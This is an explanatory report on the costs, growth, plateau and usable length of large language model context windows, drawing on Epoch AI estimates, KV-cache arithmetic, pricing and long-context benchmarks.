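# Longer AI context windows: their effects on competition between developers and on the pace of progress

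## What is a context window, and what does a long one cost to run?

A language model's context window is the most text, code, images or other material it can take into account at once, including its own output. Developers measure it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Windows held a few thousand tokens in 2022, and by 2024 some held a million or more. Developers advertise the size of their windows, and a longer one may win them customers. It may also help researchers build better models, which would extend its effects well beyond one product. Both possibilities depend on cost, since a company that cannot afford to serve long inputs gains little from accepting them.

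### What fits in a window

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, according to Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of an English word per token, but the rate varies with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two windows of the same advertised length can therefore hold different amounts of text. Anthropic says the tokenizer in its Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. The software site AI Toolbox therefore estimates that a million tokens equal about 555,000 words on those models, compared with 750,000 under the rule of thumb.

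Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A novel of 100,000 words takes between 133,000 and 180,000 tokens, so a million-token window holds five to seven of them. If a line of code takes ten tokens, the same window holds 100,000 lines, which is a sizeable program but a small part of the code at a large software company. Video uses up tokens faster. Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's documentation, which says that its Gemini models take in one frame a second at 258 tokens a frame, plus sound, or about 300 tokens a second in total. At that rate, an hour of screen recording slightly overfills a million-token window. Coarser images use fewer tokens. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists a default of 70 tokens a frame for some models, so an hour of silent video at one frame a second takes about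 250,000 tokens.

A model's input and output share its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the developer's standing instructions, tool descriptions, every earlier message and the reasoning the model writes before it answers all count toward the window.

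The text in a context window is separate from what a model learned in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. What the model learned about French grammar or Python is stored in those weights, which don't change when a user pastes in a contract. The model can use the contract only because its text is in the window, which Anthropic likens to a "working memory". In an ordinary chat, the application resends the whole conversation at every turn, and the model cannot use anything the application leaves out.

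Material in the window can improve a model's performance. For example, if the window contains fifty customer complaints that a company's staff have already sorted, the model can sort the next one by the same scheme without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

The advertised length is the longest input a model accepts. The usable length is the longest input at which the model still reaches a given accuracy on a given task, and it may be much shorter. The cost of a request depends on how many tokens it contains, not on either of these limits. As Raschka points out, a 2,000-token request to a model with a 128,000-token maximum does not incur the cost of 128,000 tokens.

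### Reading the input

Most of the cost of running a long context window comes from attention, the operation that weighs earlier tokens when a model processes a new one. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* illustrates it with the phrase "she sat by the river bank". For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query represents what information to look for in the surrounding tokens, the key represents what kind of information the token can provide, and the value holds the information itself. The model multiplies the query for "bank" with the key of every earlier token to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. "River" gets a high score, which moves the representation of "bank" towards the riverside meaning. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, each of which runs many copies of the operation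 in parallel, called heads.

Running a model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. The model scores each token against every token before it, so an input of 8,000 tokens requires about 32 million scores per attention head in each layer, and one of 16,000 requires about 128 million. Doubling the length quadruples the number of scores, which reaches about 500 billion at a million tokens.

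Attention is only part of the arithmetic, however. The model must also pass each token through its weights, and that work grows in simple proportion to length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in computing, gives a formula for the two parts together:

operations per input token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

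Epoch AI applied it to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists the model as having 32 billion active parameters, 64 attention heads and 61 layers. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the weights account for 64 billion operations per token, and attention adds about 2 million for every token of context. The two are equal at 32,000 tokens of context. At a million tokens, attention would need about 30 times as many operations as the weights.

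Engineers disagree about how much the quadratic term matters. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, left it out of his estimates because he said its effect shows only when lengths reach the millions of tokens. By Epoch AI's formula, the effect shows at shorter lengths for Kimi K2.6. Pope's claim is closer to true for models with more active parameters, because the fixed part of the work is larger, and for models with sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selected part of the earlier ones.

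### Writing the output

In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. To avoid recomputing them at every step, the chips keep them in memory, in what is called the KV cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explains that caching makes the work for each new token rise only in proportion to the length of the context. But the chips then spend most of their time fetching data, which leaves their processors idle.

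The cache grows by a fixed amount with every token:

cache size = values per token per layer × layers × bytes per value × length

In Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each layer stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, so a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, a single token takes up 327,680 bytes across the model's 80 layers. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that a million tokens would need 328 GB for one user, more than the memory of four NVIDIA H100 chips.

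Kimi K2.6 has a far smaller cache because it stores the keys and values in compressed form, a technique that DeepSeek introduced. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates the cache for models of this design as 576 values per layer × 61 layers × 1 byte per value, or 35,136 bytes a token. At that rate, 8,000 tokens take 281 MB, in line with the 280 MB that Epoch AI uses, and a million tokens would take 35 GB. The million-token figure is an extrapolation, because Kimi K2.6 has a window of 256,000 tokens according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI infrastructure. A request that filled that window would need about 9 GB.

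| Model | Values per token per layer | Layers | Bytes per value | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B | 10,240 | 40 | 2 | 819 KB | 819 GB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,048 | 126 | 2 | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 2,048 | 80 | 2 | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 61 | 2 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 576 | 61 | 1 | 35 KB | 35 GB |

The table extends Singh's figures for the Llama models and those of Zhao and colleagues for DeepSeek-V3 to a million tokens, regardless of each model's actual context window. The smallest model has the largest cache. Changes in model design have cut the cache needed per token more than twentyfold, but in every row the cache still grows linearly with context length.

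NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a current server rack, connects 72 Blackwell chips with a total of 13.4 TB of fast memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB at half a byte each. The remaining 12.9 TB could hold the caches of about 46,000 users with 8,000 tokens each, or about 370 users with a million tokens each, at 35 GB per user. The newer GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, enough for about 575 users with a million tokens each. Llama-3-70B has a larger cache, so the GB200 rack would have room for only about 40 such users.

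Speed requirements can lower these numbers further. To write each token for a user with a million-token context, the chips must read that user's entire 35 GB cache, so a 1,000-token answer, or two to three pages of text, requires reading 35 TB of data. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no fewer than 35 tokens a second, and it estimates that racks achieve only 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processors. With Epoch AI's allowance of 5 milliseconds of delay per token, one GB200 rack could then read the caches of only about 100 such users quickly enough. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, can triple the speed, which would bring the number of users back up to roughly what the memory can hold.

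Long contexts raise the cost of serving a model most by adding data that users can't share. Chips process many users' requests in a batch, reading the model's weights once per step for all of them. Pope said that without batching, the cost per token can be a thousand times higher. But batching doesn't reduce the reading of caches, because each belongs to one conversation. Singh calculates that when 32 users share a copy of Llama-3-70B, reading their caches takes more traffic than reading the weights once each user's context passes 13,400 tokens. With Kimi K2.6, fifteen users at a million tokens each are enough for cache traffic to exceed weight traffic.

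### What the world's chips could serve

Epoch AI extended the same reasoning from one rack to all the Blackwell chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. It counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It estimated that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000, and 500 million at 128,000. Output falls by a factor of 40 when the input becomes 16 times longer, because the computation needed for attention grows faster than the input.

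Epoch AI based the shortest of the three lengths on the average request in a large sample of real traffic, and the middle one on measurements of coding agents, which are programs that let a model work through a software task in many steps. It chose 128,000 tokens as the longest because coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand. The estimate assumes that every request produces 1,000 tokens of output and runs on 72-chip racks. It also assumes 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache values, speculative decoding, and a scheduling method that fills idle processors with the next batch's prefill.

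Epoch AI adjusted its theory using 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as Kimi K2.6. The unadjusted theory had overestimated speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in the fastest runs. None of the fastest tests used close to a full rack, so the headline numbers are extrapolations. The leading closed models may also differ considerably from Kimi K2.6, and their developers do not publish the details. The estimated drop between short and long requests is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, at least for models with full attention.

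Supply has since grown, and Epoch AI's trend of 3.4-fold growth a year would put the figure for 128,000-token requests near 1.7 billion by the end of 2026. Demand has been growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's measures, which it calls imperfect. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Chips that could meet all of that demand when requests are short could not meet it when they are long.

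Epoch AI's most important assumption for long sessions is that each request is a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning. A coding agent resends nearly the same history at every step, and a provider that has kept the cache can skip most of that processing. The estimate of 500 million is therefore too low for this kind of work.

### Reusing a stored cache

Developers sell this reuse as prompt caching. OpenAI stores the keys and values for the opening of a prompt, and when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, its chips load them and process only the new text. On its recent models, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs a tenth of that price, or a twentieth on the newest models. Without caching, ten requests with the same opening would cost ten times the normal price of processing that opening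 once. With caching at the one-tenth rate, they would cost 2.15 times that price, made up of 1.25 for the first request and 0.1 for each of the other nine.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a steeper discount, with fresh input at $8 per million tokens and cache reads at $0.20. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls on the same 800,000 tokens of code. Without caching, the input costs $320. If writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does on Anthropic's rate card for its earlier Mythos 5.1 model, the first call costs $8 and the other 49 cost $7.84 in total. That comes to about $16, plus the cost of any input the agent adds and any output it writes.

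The discount reflects a saving in work. By Epoch AI's formula, reading a million tokens into Kimi K2.6 would occupy an entire GB200 rack running at its peak rate for almost six seconds, or about three if the formula counted only the context before each token. Loading a finished 35 GB cache over one standard 64 GB-per-second link takes just over half a second and needs hardly any computation. Providers can therefore keep caches in cheaper storage between requests. Pope guessed from the prices and storage times on offer that some caches are kept in flash memory and others on spinning disks.

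Caching also shortens users' wait. In 2,300 trial requests, OpenAI found that the first token of the answer arrived 7% sooner with caching for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for those above 150,000.

The savings depend on the beginning of the prompt staying the same. The keys and values of each token reflect all the tokens before it, so an edit near the start makes everything stored after that point useless. OpenAI has seen customers lose the discount by putting a timestamp at the top of their prompts. Compaction, which replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, shortens the input, but the chips must then process the new version from scratch. Caches also expire. On OpenAI's recent models, they are guaranteed for only 30 minutes unless the customer pays a higher price to write them.

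Caching makes only the input cheaper. Anthropic notes that cached tokens take up as much of the window as any others, and the chips must still read the cached tokens' keys and values from memory to generate each token of the answer.

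## How fast have context windows grown, and why have the leading developers stayed near one million tokens?

Developers lengthened their windows quickly despite these costs, then largely stopped. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens, or about five pages of text. By May 2024, Google had a model that could take in 2 million. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept about 1 million.

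| Model | Developer | Date | Advertised length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | June 2020 | 2,048 |
| Claude | Anthropic | May 2023 | 100,000 |
| GPT-4 (long version) | OpenAI | June 2023 | 32,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | May 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 2024 | 2,000,000 |
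| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1,050,000 |
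| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 2026 | 1,048,576 |

The entries from June 2023 to April 2025 come from a dataset that Epoch AI built on figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Some of its dates are for a particular version of a model, so a preview may have appeared a few months earlier.

### A burst of growth and a plateau

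The longest context window grew from 2,048 tokens to 100,000 in three years, or slightly less than fourfold a year. It then grew twentyfold in one year, to 2 million. None of the three leading developers has exceeded that since.

Google has even reduced its context window. An experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro had 2 million tokens in February 2025. A month later Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1 million and said 2 million was "coming soon", but the window was still 1 million at general release, according to *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also gives a maximum of 1 million. In June 2026 FutureSearch estimated a 50% chance that Gemini 3.5 Pro would have 1 million tokens and a 46% chance that it would have 2 million. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* again announced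 1 million for the next generation.

OpenAI reached one million tokens with GPT-4.1, but its later flagship GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. OpenAI returned to a million with GPT-5.4, according to *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*, a third party's copy of Microsoft's model list. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, has exactly the same window as GPT-5.4. Anthropic's largest models, the Opus line, stayed at 200,000 tokens for two years. Opus 4.6 was the first of them to accept a million, initially in beta, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.

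The number of models with a million-token window kept growing. In Epoch AI's dataset, only Google's models had one in the summer of 2024. When Opus 4.7 was new, Anthropic offered a million tokens on three models and 200,000 on the rest. Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists a million for all four current models, including Haiku 5.5, whose input price starts at $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $8 for Fable 5.2. AI Toolbox (2026) lists about a million tokens for every current Gemini model sold to programmers, and advises them to choose by quality, speed and cost, since the models' context windows no longer differ in length.

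Meta's Llama 4 Scout is the exception among large companies, and a few start-ups advertise between 4 and 12 million tokens.

### The thirtyfold trend

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had been growing about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. From data on 123 models, the latest from June 2025, it selected every model whose window was among the ten longest on its release day. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date, which represents growth by the same factor every year. Release date accounted for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). To see how much the estimate depended on particular models, Epoch AI resampled the data a thousand times and got a 90% interval of tenfold to fiftyfold a year.

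The seventeen months since then allow a test. Two and a half years separate Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million tokens in May 2024 from November 2026, so the projected length is:

2 million × (annual growth factor)^2.5

Thirtyfold growth would have produced context windows of 9.9 billion tokens by now, with an interval of 630 million to 35 billion. The windows that the leading developers sell are about 10,000 times shorter than the central projection and 600 times shorter than the low end. Projections that start from Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens are also far above current windows. Even tenfold growth from there would have produced about 400 million tokens by now, far more than the start-ups' 12 million.

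The growth trend was already weakening when Epoch AI measured it, but the rule for selecting models hid this. The fit included only models whose context windows ranked among the ten longest so far, so the first ten models in the dataset qualified whatever their length. Llama 2 was therefore included with 4,000 tokens, even though Claude 2 had come out a week earlier with 100,000, and this lowered the start of the trend line. By February 2025 the dataset contained ten models with a million tokens or more, so the dozen later models that only matched a million were excluded. The only model to qualify after that month was Llama 4 Scout, which raised the end of the line.

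Growth in the record context length slowed from about thirty-onefold a year between July 2023 and May 2024, from Claude 2 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, to about sixfold a year from then until Llama 4 Scout. The thirtyfold figure is therefore a fair description of only one year. A later essay by Epoch AI nevertheless used it to suggest that windows far beyond a million tokens could arrive very soon, even if growth continued at only a fraction of that pace, but growth among the leading developers stopped.

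### Memory as the limit

In April 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked the chip designer Reiner Pope why no company offered more than a million tokens of context if the computation that attention requires mattered as little as Pope had said. (Google and Meta had both offered more, but the question does apply to today's leading models.) Pope answered that the limits were memory bandwidth and memory capacity, and that he didn't see a good way around either.

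His argument concerns decode, the writing stage. To produce one more token for every user in a batch, the chips must do some arithmetic and read some data, and they can do both at once. The step takes as long as the slower of the two:

arithmetic time = users × active parameters ÷ multiplications per second

memory time = (size of weights + users × context length × cache per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

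Context length appears only in the second line. While contexts are short, the processors are the bottleneck, and a somewhat longer context adds almost nothing to the cost because loading the data still takes less time than the computation. Beyond the length at which the two times are equal, the processors sit idle while data load, and the cost of each output token rises in proportion to the context. If the two times are equal at 100,000 tokens, a context of 200,000 leaves the processors idle half the time.

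Memory capacity is a separate constraint, because the caches of all the users in a batch must fit in fast memory at once. Pope doesn't expect new hardware to help much. He says NVIDIA's upcoming Rubin chips will have 288 GB of memory each, which is what each chip in the GB300 rack already has.

Pope recalled that windows grew quickly from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4 and have stayed in that range since. He took this as further evidence that costs balance there. But as the table above shows, Google had been selling a million-token window for almost two years when he spoke, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both followed. Even if costs do balance at 200,000 tokens, developers have sold windows five times as long.

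He also tried to work out the crossover from a price list. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when a request exceeded 200,000 tokens. A company with competitors has to price close to its costs, Pope reasoned, so the step probably lies near the length at which memory becomes the bottleneck. Setting the two times equal, and leaving out the weights because a large batch shares them, gives the size of the cache:

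cache per token = active parameters ÷ (compute-to-bandwidth ratio × context length)

= 100 billion ÷ (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,667 bytes

The ratio of 300 is the number of multiplications a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte, and Pope says it has stayed fairly stable across chip generations. The figure of 100 billion active parameters is his guess, and he found the result plausible, if a little small. A model with eight heads, each storing a key and a value of 128 one-byte numbers, needs 2,048 bytes per token if all its layers share one cache. A model with sparse attention could also store much more than 1,667 bytes per token and read only part of it at each step.

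### Testing the deduction on a published design

Kimi K2.6, whose design is public, looks nothing like this. Its cache takes 35,136 bytes per token, 21 times Pope's figure, and it has 32 billion active parameters, about a third of his guess. Both differences move the crossover down:

crossover = 32 billion ÷ (300 × 35,136) ≈ 3,000 tokens

Memory is the bottleneck for this model at almost any length that matters. At 200,000 tokens, reading the cache takes about 65 times as long as the arithmetic on the weights. A model with Kimi K2.6's cache would need 2.1 trillion active parameters for the two times to be equal at that length. Either Gemini 3.1 reads far less memory per token than Kimi K2.6, which is possible since Google has not published its design, or the price step has some other cause.

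Something other than memory may explain the price step at 200,000 tokens. If memory became the bottleneck there, generating a token at a million tokens of context would cost five times as much as at the step, yet the price rises by only half. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar steps, which start at the limits of their earlier models. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 cost more above 200,000 tokens, where the window of earlier Opus models ended. OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Astra above 272,000 input tokens, which was the most input that its models with 400,000-token windows accepted, according to *Azure OpenAI (Foundry)*. Both companies seem to have kept the old price for the lengths they already sold and added a surcharge for the new ones. Google's newer prices don't support the memory explanation either, since AI Toolbox marks a 200,000-token threshold only on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

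The figure of 1,667 bytes therefore deserves little weight. Pope's general argument still holds, and Kimi K2.6 strengthens it, because memory dominates the cost of writing at a much shorter context than Pope supposed. But this crossover can't be what stops windows from growing, because Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 with a window more than 80 times as long as the model's crossover. Past that point a longer context costs more, and the developer has to find customers who will pay for it.

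### What ten million tokens would cost

The table extends the figures for Kimi K2.6 to longer contexts on one GB200 rack, using Epoch AI's formula and the same cache size per token.

| Context (tokens) | Cache for one user | Users whose caches fit | Time to read the input at peak speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 35 GB | about 370 | 6 seconds |
| 10 million | 351 GB | about 37 | 9 minutes |
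| 100 million | 3.5 TB | 3 | 15 hours |
| 10 billion | 351 TB | one for every 27 racks | 18 years |

Counting only the context before each token would halve the reading times. The last row shows the length that context windows would have reached by November 2026 if thirtyfold growth had continued, and halving its reading time would not make it practical. With full rather than sparse attention, the trend could not have continued at any price that customers would pay.

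Existing machines could handle contexts of 10 million tokens, so only the cost is in question. Pope used a rough rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, or $144 an hour for a rack of 72. At that price, if every user gets 35 tokens a second and memory capacity is the only limit, writing a million tokens of output costs about $3 with contexts of a million tokens and about $31 with contexts of 10 million. Google charges $15 for a million output tokens from Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic charges $40 for Fable 5.2. The cost with the longer context would therefore be most of Anthropic's price and about twice Google's.

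The cost of reading the input rises faster, because the quadratic part of attention, which Pope set aside, dominates at these lengths. Ten times the input takes almost a hundred times the work. At the same rental price, reading a million tokens into Kimi K2.6 costs about 23 cents at peak speed, and reading 10 million costs about $22, or $2.20 per million. Real racks run well below peak speed, so the actual cost would be higher, and Gemini 4 Neon's input price is only $3 per million tokens. A developer charging today's per-token prices would therefore have a comfortable margin on a one-million-token request but hardly any on a 10-million-token request.

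These are estimates for one mid-sized model. The leading models may be larger, which raises the costs, or may use sparse attention, which lowers them. Pope said that in DeepSeek's version of sparse attention, the data read at each step grow with the square root of the context length, so a context a hundred times as long would require reading only ten times as much data. He doubted that this would allow much longer windows, because developers may already be using sparse attention and because a model that attends to too few of the earlier tokens gives worse answers.

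Google seems to have faced this choice in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window, five times as long as the one it sold, but decided against releasing it because of the high cost. The essay gives no source for this, but the arithmetic makes it easy to believe. If it is right, Google could already build a longer window when the plateau began.

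Cost explains less about the two and a half years since. Chips have improved, and newer designs store far less per token than the Llama models did. Developers could have used those savings to offer longer windows. Anthropic and Google used them at least partly to offer the same million tokens in their cheapest models. Google still limits the window in its consumer app. AI Toolbox reports that people without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens and only the two higher plans include the full million. A company that expected many customers to pay for 10 million tokens would probably have divided its computing power differently.

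### Quality and demand

Poor performance on long inputs used to be a good reason not to extend context windows further. Meta advertised a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, but Epoch AI estimated from two benchmarks that the model's accuracy fell below 80% before inputs reached 500 tokens. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on a test of finding passages in a million tokens of text, while Opus 4.6 scored 76%. Opus 4.6 was also the first Opus model with a million-token window, which makes sense given that it could make some use of one.

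By late 2026 this explanation is much weaker, at least for lengths up to a million tokens. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's harder version of that kind of test, which has eight similar passages to tell apart, with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. These tests are easier than much real work. Still, if quality had been the main obstacle, such scores should have led someone to try 2 million again, and neither company did. Quality could still be the obstacle just beyond a million tokens, since these results don't cover those lengths.

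The remaining possible explanation is low demand. Even the average coding-agent request that Epoch AI used in its estimates, at 25,000 tokens, fills less than 3% of a million-token window. Google's *Long context*, a guide for programmers, recommends leaving out any tokens the model doesn't need and warns that longer requests generally take longer to answer. However, we can't tell from averages how many customers would pay for a 10-million-token window, because a law firm with one enormous case file hardly affects the average.

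Some work outgrows a million tokens, and the developers advertise ways of handling it without lengthening the window. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra together with a new way for Codex, its coding agent, to keep and retrieve material once the window is full. Anthropic said that its earlier Fable 5 stayed focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improved its results by using notes it had written itself. Files for such notes improved Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Google likewise promises that Gemini 4 Neon copes reliably with compaction in long sessions. These are the companies' own descriptions of their products, but they show where the companies have been putting their effort. Customers want to continue past a million tokens, and they may not care whether a longer window makes that possible.

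Substitutes for a longer window are cheaper. Even if Anthropic could offer a window of 10 million tokens at Fable 5.2's rate for cached input, keeping it full would cost an agent's user $2 per step, before any charge for output. If a summary of 100,000 tokens worked nearly as well, the input would cost two cents per step.

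## How much of a long window can a model use?

A model accepts a million-token input if its developer's servers process the request without an error. Whether it answers correctly depends on which abilities the answer requires. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, distinguishes three. Recall means finding a fact stated in the input. State tracking means working out the state of something after a long series of changes. Pattern learning means inferring a regularity from many examples and applying it to a new case.

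A coding agent needs recall, state tracking and pattern learning. To change a function, it has to find where the code defines it and know what the file looks like after 200 earlier edits. It should also follow preferences that the user has shown but never written down. A longer input adds places to search when recalling a fact. It also adds steps where state tracking can go wrong, although the state the agent has to remember need not grow. But it provides more evidence of patterns, so a model that uses its whole input should learn them better.

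### The length at which accuracy falls to 80%

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated usable length as the input length at which a model's accuracy falls to 80%. It used Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well a model understands a story, and MRCR, which tests whether it can retrieve one passage from a long conversation. For each model, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length on each test, found where each line crossed 80%, and averaged the two lengths. If a model had a result on only one test, Epoch AI estimated the other from it.

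| Model | Version released | Advertised length (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

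A model's advertised window length barely predicted its usable length. OpenAI's o3 had an advertised window one-fiftieth as long as Llama 4 Scout's, but its usable length was about 270 times as long.

The usable length of the top models has clearly grown fast, but nobody can estimate the rate reliably. Epoch AI reported that it rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025, while the best single model improved 128-fold, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger figure is roughly what Epoch AI's fitted trend of 3,000-fold a year gives for the same period. That trend has a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold, and weak early models such as Qwen Turbo, with a usable length of 57 tokens, lowered its starting point, as they did for advertised length.

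The figures for individual models are also imprecise. Accuracy often falls slowly as inputs grow, so a small change in accuracy can greatly change the length at which it drops to 80%. If a model loses five percentage points with every tenfold increase in length, scoring five points higher at every length makes its usable length ten times as long. Epoch AI's data contain two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same March 2025 version date, one at 122,505 tokens and the other at 13,643. The June version's figure of 877,000 tokens is partly extrapolated, since Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000.

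Epoch AI also chose the easiest version of MRCR, which contains one passage similar to the right one. In the version with seven similar passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth of its usable length in the easiest version.

### Telling similar passages apart

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, such as poems and essays, and some of the requests are nearly identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one piece, for example the third of eight poems about rain. Searching for "rain" would find all eight, so the model must keep track of their order. Researchers call the similar passages needles.

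A model that scores well on simple recall tests can still be weak on MRCR. Yen and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on inputs of 128,000 tokens. It scored 99% on a mix of simple recall tests but 63% on MRCR with four needles. Its score on the same MRCR test was 91% at 8,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, the highest of any leading model at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* specifies that this score is for the eight-needle version of the test. The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2% at a million tokens, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blogger's summary of Anthropic's test report. At 256,000 tokens it scored 59.2%, compared with 91.9% for Opus 4.6.

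Both the model and the test settings had changed. The blogger reports that Opus 4.6 could think for up to 64,000 tokens before answering, and that Anthropic credits this mode with the better scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, likewise understood that Opus 4.6 had used a very large thinking budget that Opus 4.7 does not support. Morph's *Claude Opus 4.7* confirms that Anthropic removed fixed thinking budgets from the newer model, which adjusts the length of its thinking automatically.

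Longer thinking probably explains much of the gap, since it also had a large effect on earlier models. Epoch AI's data list four models twice, once with a label that appears to mean an 8,000-token thinking budget. Their usable lengths were four to eight times as long with the budget. Running Opus 4.6 without its large budget would show how much of the drop came from the settings. The drop affects customers whatever its cause, because they cannot restore the old setting. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, this later model also rejects requests with a fixed budget.

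GPT-6 Astra later scored 96.3%, also with eight needles, so the drop was not permanent across the industry. Leading models can now find a specified passage in a very long input, even among close copies.

### Length with difficulty held constant

When accuracy falls on longer inputs, the length may not be the cause. In the GraphWalks benchmark, for instance, the model must trace connections through a network, and longer inputs contain larger networks, so the problem itself also gets harder.

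In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber isolated the effect of input length by keeping each task the same and adding only irrelevant text. They work at Chroma, which builds retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long inputs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the basic test, they hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They used eight input lengths and placed the sentence at eleven positions.

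Accuracy fell as the inputs grew. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less similar wording, although the better models could answer the same questions on short inputs. Adding a sentence that almost answered the question lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. For example, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, one such sentence gave the best advice from a college professor. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences, but Hong and colleagues did not find out why.

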